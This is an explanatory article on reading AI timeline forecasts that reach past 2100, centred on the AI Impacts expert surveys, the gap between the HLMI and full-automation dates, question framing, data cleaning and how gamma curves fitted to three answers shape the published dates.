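# Interpreting AI timeline forecasts that extend beyond the year 2100

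## Dates beyond 2100 and the terms needed to read them

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, often the ability to do all the work that people do. Researchers produce these forecasts by surveying experts, building mathematical models of progress, or collecting the judgements of practised forecasters. In many published forecasts, the date by which the chance reaches 50% falls before or around the middle of this century, but in some it falls after 2100.

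Several of the late dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2023 results. On average, the AI researchers who took part gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that they would be able to do so in every occupation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two descriptions cover nearly the same event.

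### What HLMI and FAOL mean

The question about tasks concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question about occupations concerns full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable.

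For both questions, respondents should ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and consider feasibility, not adoption. The 2116 date therefore refers to when full automation becomes feasible, not to when the last human job disappears. If a society could automate every occupation but waited decades to do so, the FAOL date would not change.

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to name an occupation they could not automate. Grace and colleagues accept that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) seems to imply full automation of labor (FAOL), or to come close to it. On that reading, the forecast date for FAOL should be no later than the date for HLMI. In 2016, 2022 and 2023 it was more than sixty years later. They do not know why, but they think the wording of the questions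 may explain some or all of the gap.

Secondary sources can pair these figures with the wrong definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect but describes HLMI as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. It sets a lower bar than "every task", so a long gap would be much less surprising under it.

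### The headline dates by survey wave

The table gives the year by which the combined forecast of each wave reached 50%.

| Survey wave | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 or 2138 | 75 or 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The results of the December 2024 wave appeared in September 2026, and the figures given here for that wave come from Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site. The FAOL date in that wave was 2098, the first to fall before 2100.

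Some of the entries are less certain than a four-digit year suggests. For FAOL in 2016, Grace and colleagues give 2136, while a prediction-market page, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, gives 2138. The market page is also a year off on HLMI in 2023, so 2136 is the safer figure. For HLMI in 2022, Portfolio gives 2059 and the survey's own paper gives 2060. The discrepancy is larger for FAOL in 2023. The survey's paper gives a 50% date of 2116, but Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the answers using the original curve type and averaging method and got 2110. Six years is small beside the 69-year gap, but it is a reason to read the FAOL dates only as "early in the next century".

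Articles report the FAOL dates less often than the HLMI dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the preprint of the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI result, one gave both, and the other 13 gave neither.

### Who answered

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 it contacted a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 people (17%) responded. For 2023 it widened the pool to six venues. The team found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses (15%), according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The team offered respondents $50 each. The 2024 survey went to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%), according to Portfolio, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had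 invited by mistake. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in *FAQ* (2025) that the response rate was somewhat higher in 2016 than in 2023, but she gives no figure.

Each date is based on fewer people's answers than these totals suggest, because the researchers assigned most questions to random subsets of respondents. In 2023, the HLMI date was based on 1,714 answers and the FAOL date on 774.

A response rate of 15% could bias the results if the people who replied think differently from those who did not. Grace argues that any such bias is small because the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. But the team found that researchers whose first degree was from Asia were less likely to respond than others and expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample might have produced somewhat earlier dates. Such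 bias cannot easily explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because both questions went to random subsets of the same pool.

The respondents are experts in AI research, but Grace and colleagues found that only 7.6% of them had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Grace advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

### Reading a forecast curve

A date such as 2116 is one point on a curve, and an invented example with round numbers shows how such a curve works. Suppose that in 2023 someone believes the event has a chance of 0.8% a year of happening, for as long as it has not happened yet. This is the hazard rate: the probability per year that the event happens now, given that it has not happened before. Write h for the hazard rate and t for the number of years after 2023. The survival probability, which is the probability that the event has still not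 happened after t years, is

S(t) = e^(−ht), with h = 0.008.

The probability that the event has happened by time t is F(t) = 1 − S(t). Forecasters usually plot F, which is called the cumulative distribution function (CDF). If the hazard rate changes over time, the sum of the yearly hazard rates up to t replaces the product ht.

| Year | Years after 2023 | CDF | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|
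| 2033 | 10 | 7.7% | 92.3% |
| 2043 | 20 | 14.8% | 85.2% |
| 2073 | 50 | 33.0% | 67.0% |
| 2110 | 87 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 2311 | 288 | 90.0% | 10.0% |

Reading the table from right to left gives percentile dates, the years in which the CDF reaches a chosen probability. The 50% date, or median, is 2110 here, and the 90% date is 2311. The median is easily mistaken for the most likely single year, which in this example is the first one, with a chance of about 0.8%, compared with about 0.4% for 2110. The same forecaster gives the event a one-in-three chance of happening by 2073.

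Suppose a survey had asked this person for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years, as AI Impacts did for FAOL. The answers would be the first three rows of the table. They make up the elicited range, the span of years and probabilities covered by the questions or answers, which ends at 2073 and 33%. Everything later is the tail of the distribution, which here holds two thirds of the probability. Finding the 50% date requires extrapolation, which means reading the curve outside the elicited range.

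The extrapolated date depends on the hazard rate after 2073, which cannot be inferred from the three survey answers. If the rate stays at 0.8%, the 50% date is 2110. If it doubles in 2073, the date is 2091, and if it halves, the date is 2146.

The survey's own FAOL curve has a very long tail. In Adamczewski's recalculation for 2023, it reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843. The rise from 20% to 50% takes 59 years, and the rise from 50% to 80% takes 733. The average hazard rate is therefore about 0.8% a year between 2051 and 2110, and about 0.13% a year from then until 2843. No respondent was asked for a hazard rate, so the drop comes from both the answers and the later arithmetic.

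The HLMI forecast also has a tail beyond 2100, which its 50% date alone doesn't show. Adamczewski's 20%, 50% and 80% dates for HLMI, calculated with the same method, are 2031, 2047 and 2110, which leaves one fifth of the probability for the years after 2110. Whether a forecast "extends beyond 2100" therefore depends partly on which percentile its publisher reports.

### From a question to a published date

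Four steps lead from the questionnaire to a date such as 2116.

1. The researchers ask a question in one of two forms. In the fixed-years framing they name the years and ask for probabilities: for FAOL, the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (for HLMI, 10, 20 and 40). In the fixed-probabilities framing they name the probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and ask how many years it will take to reach each. Half of the respondents get each form.
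2. The respondent types three numbers. Together with the three numbers in the question, they make three pairs of a year and a probability.
3. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs. AI Impacts uses the CDF of the gamma distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers.
4. The analysts average the curves. For every year they take the mean of all the individual probabilities, and the result is what AI Impacts calls the aggregate forecast. The year in which this averaged curve crosses 50% is the headline date.

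The respondents take no part in the last two steps. They entered numbers in text fields, as Adamczewski points out, and never saw the curves that the analysts drew through those numbers. Half of the sample answered in probabilities and the other half in years, so the analysts drew a full curve for each person to make the two kinds of answers comparable.

### Three ways to arrive at a date after 2100

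Some late dates are forecasts that people stated themselves, though often as round numbers. In the 2023 survey's fixed-probabilities framing, respondents could enter any number of years, and the median answer for a 90% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 100 years, or 2123.

Other dates, including the FAOL dates of 2116 and 2164 and the 80% date of 2843, are points on a fitted curve. They may be close to or far from what respondents would have said if the researchers had asked.

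The remaining late dates come from models. A model is a set of explicit assumptions from which a researcher calculates a probability for each year. Grace and colleagues list the medians of several models, taken from a 2023 literature review by Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla. The semi-informative priors model and the phase transitions model have medians after 2100, and an insight-based model has a median after 3000. Other models in the list have medians of 2052 and 2064. A model's date depends on its assumptions, and the researcher who built it may expect a different date.

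A single published figure can mix stated years with extrapolated ones. In the fixed-years half of the 2023 survey, the last year in the FAOL question was 2073, so those respondents' curves are extrapolated for 43 years to reach 2116. In the other half, many respondents entered years later than 2100 themselves, and the averaged curve does not distinguish these answers from the extrapolations.

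## What respondents were asked and how they answered

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent to the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities framing and used that framing throughout the person's survey to limit confusion. It asked some respondents about HLMI and others about FAOL, so the 2023 dates of 2047 and 2116 come from four separate groups of researchers. For HLMI, 837 people answered in the fixed-years framing and 875 in the fixed-probabilities framing. For FAOL, roughly 390 people answered in each framing.

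### The wording of the questions

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) shows the questions as respondents saw them, and AI Impacts describes the 2023 questions as nearly identical. The team expected the survey to take about 15 minutes. On the opening page, it acknowledged that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked respondents for their current best guesses.

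The HLMI page gave the definition and an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Three empty boxes followed, marked "years" in one framing and "%" in the other, with no box for "never".

The FAOL page was longer. Respondents first gave three numbers for each of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and gave three numbers for that one too. They read the definition of full automation of labor only after answering these questions, and then gave three numbers for it, the 16th to 18th on the page. The page had no instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

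Grace and colleagues explain that the last horizon in the HLMI question was mistakenly set at 40 years instead of 50 in an earlier survey, and that they kept it so the waves would stay comparable. As a result, nobody in the 2023 fixed-years groups gave a probability for any year after 2063 for HLMI, or after 2073 for FAOL.

### Answers in the fixed-years framing

Adamczewski published summaries of the raw 2023 answers, with no curves fitted to them. In the tables below, "middle 70%" is the range from the 15th to the 85th percentile of the answers.

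| Years ahead | HLMI median | HLMI mean | HLMI middle 70% | FAOL median | FAOL mean | FAOL middle 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 0–50% | 0% | 6% | 0–10% |
| 20 | 30% | 35% | 4–75% | 2% | 12% | 0–30% |
| 40 | 50% | 55% | 10–95% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| 50 | not asked | not asked | not asked | 10% | 25% | 0–60% |

On average, the FAOL group gave full automation a 25% chance by 2073, the last year in the question. The group's average therefore reaches 50% after the period the question covered. At least 15% of the group gave 60% or more for 2073, so some individuals did reach 50% within that period. For everyone who answered below 50% for 2073, the analysts had to estimate the 50% date.

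For HLMI, by contrast, the average answer for 40 years ahead was 55%, so this group's average passed 50% before 2063, within the years respondents had considered. The HLMI median can be found without extrapolation in either framing.

### Answers in the fixed-probabilities framing

| Probability | HLMI median | HLMI middle 70% | FAOL median | FAOL middle 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 2–20 years | 40 years | 10–100 years |
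| 50% | 20 years | 7–50 years | 70 years | 20–200 years |
| 90% | 50 years | 15–100 years | 100 years | 35–500 years |

Respondents gave the late dates in this table themselves. At least 15% of the FAOL group put the date for a 90% chance at 2523 or later. The median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years, or 2093, but at least 15% of the group answered 200 years or more. For a 10% chance, at least 15% answered 100 years or more.

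The disagreement among respondents is as notable as how late their answers were. The middle 70% of answers for the year by which FAOL has an even chance of happening range from 2043 to 2223, a spread that the median alone does not show.

### How a few answers of "never" produce a mean of 784,000 years

The mean answers in the fixed-probabilities framing look absurd. For FAOL, they are about 508,000 years for a 10% chance, 784,000 years for 50% and 1.01 million years for 90%. This is probably because Grace and colleagues, when cleaning the data, replaced some respondents' answers of "never" or "infinity" with 100,000,000 years.

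In a group of about 390 people, one replacement of this kind raises the mean by roughly 256,000 years, so two, three and four replacements would produce means close to the three reported. The HLMI figures fit the same explanation. Among 875 people, one replacement adds about 114,000 years, and four would produce the reported mean of 457,000 years for a 90% chance of HLMI. The mean for a 50% chance is only 1,310 years, so nobody in the group can have answered "never" to that question. A single answer of a million years would account for most of that mean.

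Readers can learn almost nothing from these means about what researchers expect. The median is the same whether an extreme answer counts as a thousand years or a hundred million. Grace and colleagues also found that their results did not depend on the number they substituted for "never", because they average probabilities rather than years. In the 2022 survey, they had used the largest number any other respondent gave.

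By this calculation, only about 1% of the FAOL group answered "never". That probably understates how many doubted that full automation would ever come, since people tend to enter a number in a box marked "years". In the fixed-years framing, at least 15% of the FAOL group entered a 0% chance of full automation within 50 years. Some may have meant "never", others "not by 2073", and others a chance too small to bother with, but respondents couldn't indicate which on the form.

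Another cleaning rule affects very late answers. Some respondents typed a calendar year, such as 2033, where the question asked for a number of years, so the team treated every number between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year and subtracted 2023. This rule would change an intended answer of 2,500 years to 477 years.

### Whether 100 or 500 years is an estimate

The shorter times in the second table are fairly fine-grained (2, 5, 7 and 15 years), but those of a century or more are 100, 200 and 500 years. People who write 500 years for a 90% chance have probably not weighed it against 400 or 600. They may mean "several centuries" or "much longer than I can foresee".

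In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz noticed the same habit in answers to the survey's questions about human extinction. Respondents chose 5% or 10% and almost never a number such as 7%, so the median moves in jumps. When 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, the median was 5%, and when a different wording raised that share to 51%, the median doubled to 10%. He thinks about 8% would describe the typical view better than either.

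His example concerns probabilities, but medians of years can jump in the same way. Suppose that many respondents write 50 years, many write 100, and few write anything in between. If slightly more than half answer 50 or less, the median is 50. If a handful of them switch to 100, the median becomes 100. The median of 100 years for a 90% chance of FAOL could be partly an accident of this kind.

The published 50% date is not very sensitive to how literally one takes the largest answers. A respondent whose 50% answer is 200 years adds little probability to the years before 2116, whether their 90% answer is 500 years or 5,000. An 80% date several centuries away, such as 2843, is much more sensitive to the largest answers.

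Since few respondents had thought extensively about the subject, even a date that they stated themselves can be a very rough guess.

### Why asking for probabilities gives later dates

The choice of framing changes the forecast considerably. In 2023, the combined curve for HLMI reached 50% in 2057 (34 years) among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, and in 2040 (17 years) among those who gave years for fixed probabilities. AI Impacts assigned people to the framings at random, so a difference in who answered is unlikely to explain the gap. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022.

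This difference appears in the raw medians, so curve fitting did not create it. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a given chance of HLMI gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years.

Answers about ordinary jobs also differed depending on whether respondents stated probabilities or years. In Adamczewski's summary of the answers about retail salespeople, the median respondent who stated probabilities gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2043. Among those who stated years, about 85% put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier.

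The raw answers for FAOL can be compared only at certain points. At least 15% of those who stated years gave 20 years or less for a 50% chance, while fewer than 15% of those who stated probabilities gave 50% or more at 20 years. The difference is smaller for a 10% chance, which the median respondent reached after 40 years in one framing and after 50 in the other.

Nobody has established why this happens. One possible reason is that only one form of the question requires respondents to accept that the probability will eventually reach 90%. Respondents who are asked when it will do so, and doubt that it ever will, have to write "never" in a box meant for a number, whereas those asked for a probability for 2073 can express the same doubt by typing a zero.

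Misunderstanding may also contribute to late forecasts. The fixed-years question asks for the chance that the event happens *within* 10, 20 and 50 years, so the probability should never fall from one period to the next. Some respondents seem to have divided 100% among the periods instead. Across all milestones, Grace and colleagues checked 17,793 sets of answers and removed 555 in which the probability fell over time. They removed another 117 that added up to 100%, from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. But a respondent who misread the question and typed 20%, 30% and 50% would normally have passed the check. That respondent meant a 100% chance within 50 years but was recorded as giving 50%, which makes the forecast later. We don't know how many such answers remain.

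In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues say they do not know which framing is more accurate, so they weight both equally. The HLMI date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between two groups whose dates differ by 17 years, and neither group's own curve gives it.

### Why FAOL comes so much later than HLMI

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is also visible before any curve fitting, though later steps of the analysis can widen or narrow it. Among respondents who stated years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among those who stated probabilities, the median for 20 years ahead was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

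Grace and colleagues suggest several possible explanations.

**Tasks and occupations.** Respondents may not have seen an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A surgeon operates, but also takes responsibility for patients, deals with emergencies and works with a team. Someone who thinks of "tasks" as separate, well-defined pieces of work could believe that machines will do each piece before they can do the whole job. The definition of HLMI largely excludes this view because it covers *every* task, but respondents may have read it less strictly than intended.

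The dates for single occupations fit this explanation. In the 2023 aggregate forecasts, the 50% dates for surgeons and AI researchers both fall after the 50% date for HLMI, although HLMI would cover the tasks that make up those jobs. So the conflict between tasks and occupations appears even when respondents consider one job, not only when the FAOL question asks about "all" occupations.

The preprint suggests that people might include physical manipulation when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Other survey answers count against this as the main reason the occupation and task answers differ. Respondents expected AI researchers, who do little manual work, to be automatable later than surgeons. When they named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automatable, their answers fell most often into computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences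 (77) and healthcare practitioners (56).

Before answering the FAOL question, respondents considered four specific jobs and tried to think of one that would be especially hard to automate. Thinking through examples could have made full automation seem further away. People who were asked the HLMI question did no such exercise and may not have thought about the hardest cases. Even if this explains the difference, the FAOL answers aren't necessarily worse, because the exercise may have corrected careless optimism as easily as it introduced a bias. Researchers could measure the effect by asking a random subset of the FAOL group the FAOL question first.

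Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The others could allow for war, economic collapse or anything else that might stop research, which would make their dates later.

Judging by the raw answers, the instruction probably accounts for at most part of the gap. For ten years ahead, the mean probability was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. If the events were identical and disruption were the only difference between the questions, respondents would have to believe that science has at most a one-in-three chance (6.0 ÷ 18.3) of getting through the next ten years without major disruption. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it is hard to believe that the average one is.

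Respondents may have estimated when machines *will* do all jobs rather than when they *could*. The page's opening definition and its question about the last occupation both included an instruction to think about feasibility, but the FAOL question did not. The phrase "full automation of labor" also sounds like a description of an economy that has already been automated. Even specialists have read it this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This shows that the mistake is easy to make, though not that respondents made it.

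### Whether the two dates can both be right

Mowshowitz argues that the dates make no sense together. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2047, that includes AI research. They would then have almost seventy years to improve themselves, yet the forecasts imply that some occupation would still be beyond them. He could accept the gap if respondents expected society to keep machines out of at least one job, but then their answer would be about adoption rather than capability.

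His objection is valid against anyone who treats the two dates as one sequence of events, with HLMI arriving in 2047 and the last occupation being automated in 2116. It does not show that individual researchers contradicted themselves, because no respondent gave both dates. Still, AI Impacts drew both groups at random from the same pool, so many respondents would presumably have given conflicting answers if asked both questions separately. Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question, so he combines them into a single forecast.

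Mowshowitz prefers the HLMI date, which he considers late but reasonable, because he thinks researchers reason more clearly about that question. He gives no direct evidence for this, but a third set of survey questions offers some support. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they began working in it, and Grace and colleagues projected that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But the projection has little bearing on when the last occupation becomes automatable, because it concerns single research areas and, as the team points out, it is unclear what share of areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

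Grace and colleagues see the large framing effects as a reason to doubt the accuracy of the answers to any one version of a question. Mowshowitz goes further and advises readers to treat 2116 as "not meaningful", except for comparison with other estimates that use similar wording. AI Impacts says that much of the data from a 2019 follow-up survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who changed the definition of HLMI, is not directly comparable with its own.

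Answers to identically worded questions changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues compared the mean years by which respondents expected a 50% chance of FAOL, leaving out the most extreme answers. The 2023 mean was about 38 years earlier, with a confidence interval of 13 to 62 years.

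## Fitting a curve to three answers

A fitted curve gives a probability for every year, so analysts can combine answers from the two framings. They can also compare HLMI with FAOL, even though their last horizons differ, and one wave with another, even though "within 20 years" means a different calendar year in each.

The method dates from the 2016 wave. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points by least squares, and AI Impacts has kept the procedure since. Other papers adopted it, including *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), another expert survey, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). Adamczewski points out that the survey's analysts never justified their choice of the gamma, and he knows of no strong argument for any particular family of curves.

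### The gamma distribution

A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ (theta), both greater than zero. Its density, which is the probability per year at t years after the survey, is

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k).

Γ(k) is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Here it makes the total probability equal 1. The CDF, F(t), is the area under the density from 0 to t.

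Changing θ stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling θ doubles the number of years until each percentile date. Changing k changes the curve's shape. With k = 1 the hazard rate is constant, so the earlier example of 0.8% a year was a gamma distribution with k = 1 and θ = 125 years. With a larger k, the curve stays near zero for a while and then climbs more steeply.

Call the respondent's three probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the matching years t₁, t₂ and t₃. Analysts look for the k and θ that make the squared error as small as possible:

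E = (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

No simple formula gives the best pair of values, so a computer repeatedly adjusts the pair to reduce the error until it can find no further improvement. Zhang and colleagues used a standard routine for this in the statistics language R.

### One respondent's fit

Suppose a respondent in 2023 gives a 10% chance of FAOL within 20 years, 50% within 50 years and 90% within 200 years. The table shows the best θ for four values of k, and each resulting curve's probabilities for the respondent's three dates.

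| k | θ (years) | 20 years (stated: 10%) | 50 years (stated: 50%) | 200 years (stated: 90%) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5 | 20.6% | 43.9% | 90.1% | 0.0150 |
| 2 | 31.4 | 13.4% | 47.3% | 98.7% | 0.0096 |
| 2.4 | 24.6 | 11.7% | 48.8% | 99.5% | 0.0094 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 9.4% | 50.0% | 99.8% | 0.0097 |

The error is smallest at about k = 2.4, so that curve would enter the aggregate forecast. It is close to the first two answers but far from the third. The respondent gave a 10% chance that full automation would take more than 200 years, but the fitted curve gives only 0.5%. The curve reaches 90% after about 110 years, in 2133, whereas the respondent's answer was 2223.

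The curve with k = 1 matches the 200-year answer almost exactly but misses the other two by 11 and 6 percentage points, so its error is larger.

### Why two parameters cannot match three answers

Two points determine both k and θ. The gamma curve that passes exactly through this respondent's 10% and 50% answers has a k of about 2.9 and reaches 90% after about 101 years. If the respondent's 90% answer is any other number, no gamma curve can match all three answers exactly.

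The fit can also give a date that is too late. The FAOL group's median answers were evenly spaced, at 40, 70 and 100 years. A gamma distribution always has a longer stretch from 50% to 90% than from 10% to 50%, so a curve through the first two of these answers reaches 90% at about 112 years instead of 100.

When a curve cannot match all three answers, the fit with the smallest squared error often misses mainly at one of the outer ones. If a respondent says 90%, a curve that is too high at that point can be wrong by at most 10 percentage points, which adds at most 0.01 to the squared error. The same limit applies to a curve that is too low at the 10% answer. At the 50% answer, the error can be as large as 50 points, which adds 0.25.

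Adamczewski found this pattern in the real answers. He ranked the fits in the fixed-probabilities framing by quality and plotted nine from the worse half. The median fit was acceptable. Some of the worst curves passed exactly through two of the answers but far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. He informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

In one case, the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The difference is small in percentage points, but Adamczewski calculates that the fitted odds are 777 times the respondent's odds of 9 to 1. The curve therefore reduced the chance of waiting longer than 150 years from one in ten to about one in 7,000.

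### Log loss

Adamczewski recommends replacing squared error with log loss, which for each answer p and fitted probability q is

−[p · log(q) + (1 − p) · log(1 − q)].

Like squared error, it is smallest when q equals p. But as q approaches 100%, log(1 − q) falls without limit, so a curve that leaves almost no chance of a later date gets a large penalty if the respondent left a 10% chance.

For the respondent whose odds changed 777-fold, squared error penalizes the move from 90% to 99.98% about as much as moving someone from 50% to 60%, while log loss penalizes it as much as moving someone from 50% to 91%.

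Refitting the invented respondent from the table with log loss gives a k of about 1.3 and a θ of about 65 years.

| | 20 years | 50 years | 200 years | Reaches 50% after | Reaches 90% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50 years | 200 years |
| Least squares | 11.7% | 48.8% | 99.5% | 51 years | 110 years |
| Log loss | 15.6% | 40.3% | 92.2% | 64 years | 182 years |

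Log loss restores most of the tail, but the curve reaches 50% fourteen years later than the respondent said. A gamma distribution cannot match these answers under any loss function, and the choice of loss only determines where the curve is wrong. For forecasts beyond 2100, the better tail seems worth the error in the 50% date. Someone interested only in the 50% date might prefer least squares here.

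### Curves that pass through all three answers

Another solution is to use more adaptable curves. Adamczewski developed what he calls flexible distributions, which interpolate a smooth, simple curve through all the stated points. They need no loss function because there is no error to minimise. Analysts can also give them a lower or an upper bound.

An extra parameter alone does not seem to guarantee a fit. The generalised gamma distribution has three parameters, but after extensive trials Adamczewski concluded that it cannot match every set of three answers. He has not proved this, and he knows of no standard three-parameter family that can match every set.

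The flexible distributions come from a paid service's proprietary method. He published the fitted curves for the survey, so outsiders can check the results but not the full derivation. Interpolation determines a curve's shape only between answers. If a respondent's last answer is 10% by 2073, a curve that passes exactly through it still needs an assumption about every later year.

### When the 50% date lies beyond the answers

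In the fixed-years framing, small differences in fit can move the extrapolated date by decades. For example, a respondent might give the FAOL group's median answers: 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 gives 0.5%, 2.0% and 10.0% at those points, while one with k = 2.5 and θ = 62 gives 0.3%, 1.4% and 10.0%. The curves differ there by at most about half a percentage point, which is a finer distinction than most people could intend in a survey answer.

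The first curve reaches 50% after 158 years, in 2181, and the second after 135 years, in 2158. Their 90% dates are about 80 years apart. The least-squares curve lies between the two and reaches 50% around 2172. The respondent gave no answer above 10%, so that date depends almost entirely on how the curve bends at low probabilities.

### Answers of 0% and "never"

At least 15% of the fixed-years respondents gave a 0% chance of FAOL within 50 years. They must also have entered 0% for 10 and 20 years, because the team removed answers in which the probability fell as the number of years rose. Grace and colleagues describe their cleaning rules in detail but mention none for three zeros. Adamczewski published his code in a public repository, *espai*, under the user name tadamcz. The repository's documentation lists five types of curve and three loss functions but no special rule for three zeros.

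A gamma CDF is above zero at every date after the survey, so it can never match three answers of 0% exactly, but it gets arbitrarily close as it shifts to later dates. With k = 10 and θ = 20 years, it gives 0.03% after 50 years and reaches 50% after about 193 years. With θ = 200 years, it gives practically zero after 50 years and reaches 50% after about 1,930 years. Both are nearly perfect fits, so without a special rule, the fitted date depends on where the computer starts its search and when it stops.

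Log loss does not help, because it also keeps falling as the curve moves further into the future. No curve family can determine a later date from three answers of zero.

Answers of "never" were recorded as 100 million years, and the fitted curve depends on how many of a person's three answers were "never". The averages discussed earlier are consistent with four people in the FAOL group giving that answer: two for all three probabilities, one for 50% and 90%, and one for 90% only.

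- If only the 90% answer is "never", least squares practically discards it. Someone who puts 10% at 100 years and 50% at 500 gets a curve through those two points that reaches 90% after roughly 1,500 years. The missed answer adds 0.01 to the squared error, and it would add the same if the substitute were 10,000 years instead of 100 million.
- If the 50% and 90% answers are both "never", and the 10% answer is 100 years, the best curve is almost flat. It reaches 50% after about nine million years, but to stay so flat it also has to start high, with about 7% in the first ten years.
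- If all three are "never", the respondent has assigned three different probabilities to the same year. The best any curve can do is pass through their average, 50%, at 100 million years. The answers do not determine its shape, though with any ordinary k the probability stays close to zero for the whole of this millennium.

An answer of a million years has much the same effect as "never" in the same box. These cases help explain why the size of the substitute made no difference to the results. They also show that the substitution does not preserve what the respondents meant, since a person who thinks the chance will never reach 90% can end up with a curve that passes 90% in the 36th century.

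### How much the choice of curve changes the combined forecast

Adamczewski found that the poor fits hardly distorted the combined forecast, though he had expected them to. Switching from squared error to log loss made almost no visible difference to the forecast, and neither did switching from gamma curves to flexible ones. He got similar results with the Weibull distribution (another two-parameter family) and the generalised gamma, trying both loss functions with each. His finding is credible partly because it weakens the case for his own product.

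He suggests that the good fits outnumber the bad ones, but says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small. Several of his plots of the fitting errors showed a clear bias in one direction, although in most of them about 80% of the errors were close to zero.

The evidence consists of plots of the combined curves. Adamczewski does not list the dates that different curve families produce when everything else stays the same. His preferred forecast also changes the averaging method and merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, so its dates do not isolate the effect of the curve.

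A barely visible difference matters more where the combined curve is flatter. Between 20% and 50%, a change of one percentage point moves a date by about six months on Adamczewski's recalculated HLMI curve and by about two years on his FAOL curve. Between 50% and 80%, the same change moves an FAOL date by about 24 years on average, and probably by more near 80%, where the curve is flatter. Two curves that look identical on a plot could therefore have 80% dates many decades apart.

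The finding gives good support to the HLMI date of 2047 and reasonable support to an FAOL date early in the next century, but almost no support to the date of 2843. About 7.5% of the whole FAOL group gave three zeros, and the position of their curves after 2073 is close to arbitrary. Their share alone equals a quarter of the 30 percentage points between 50% and 80%.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast in their 2019 survey when they compared gamma-based forecasts with LOESS, a smoothing method that assumes no particular curve family. The 50% date stayed close to 2060 whichever method they used, but their main gamma-based forecast rose more steeply than the LOESS curve. The two also combine respondents' answers differently, so the gamma may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues think it contributes because it eventually forces every respondent's probability towards 100%, and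 they advise readers to keep this in mind when interpreting the far tails.

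## How different curves behave beyond the last answer

Two curves can nearly match over the years a survey asks about and still give later dates that differ by centuries. Comparing a late date with what the survey answers establish on their own helps show how much of that date depends on the choice of curve.

### Limits that need no curve

A CDF never falls and never exceeds 100%. If a respondent gives a 30% chance within 50 years, the probability at 100 or 500 years could therefore be anything from 30% to 100%. It could reach 50% in year 51, in year 5000, or never.

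Answers in the fixed-probabilities framing narrow the range because they reach higher probabilities. Someone who gives 10% at 20 years, 50% at 50 years and 90% at 200 years must put the probability at 100 years between 50% and 90%.

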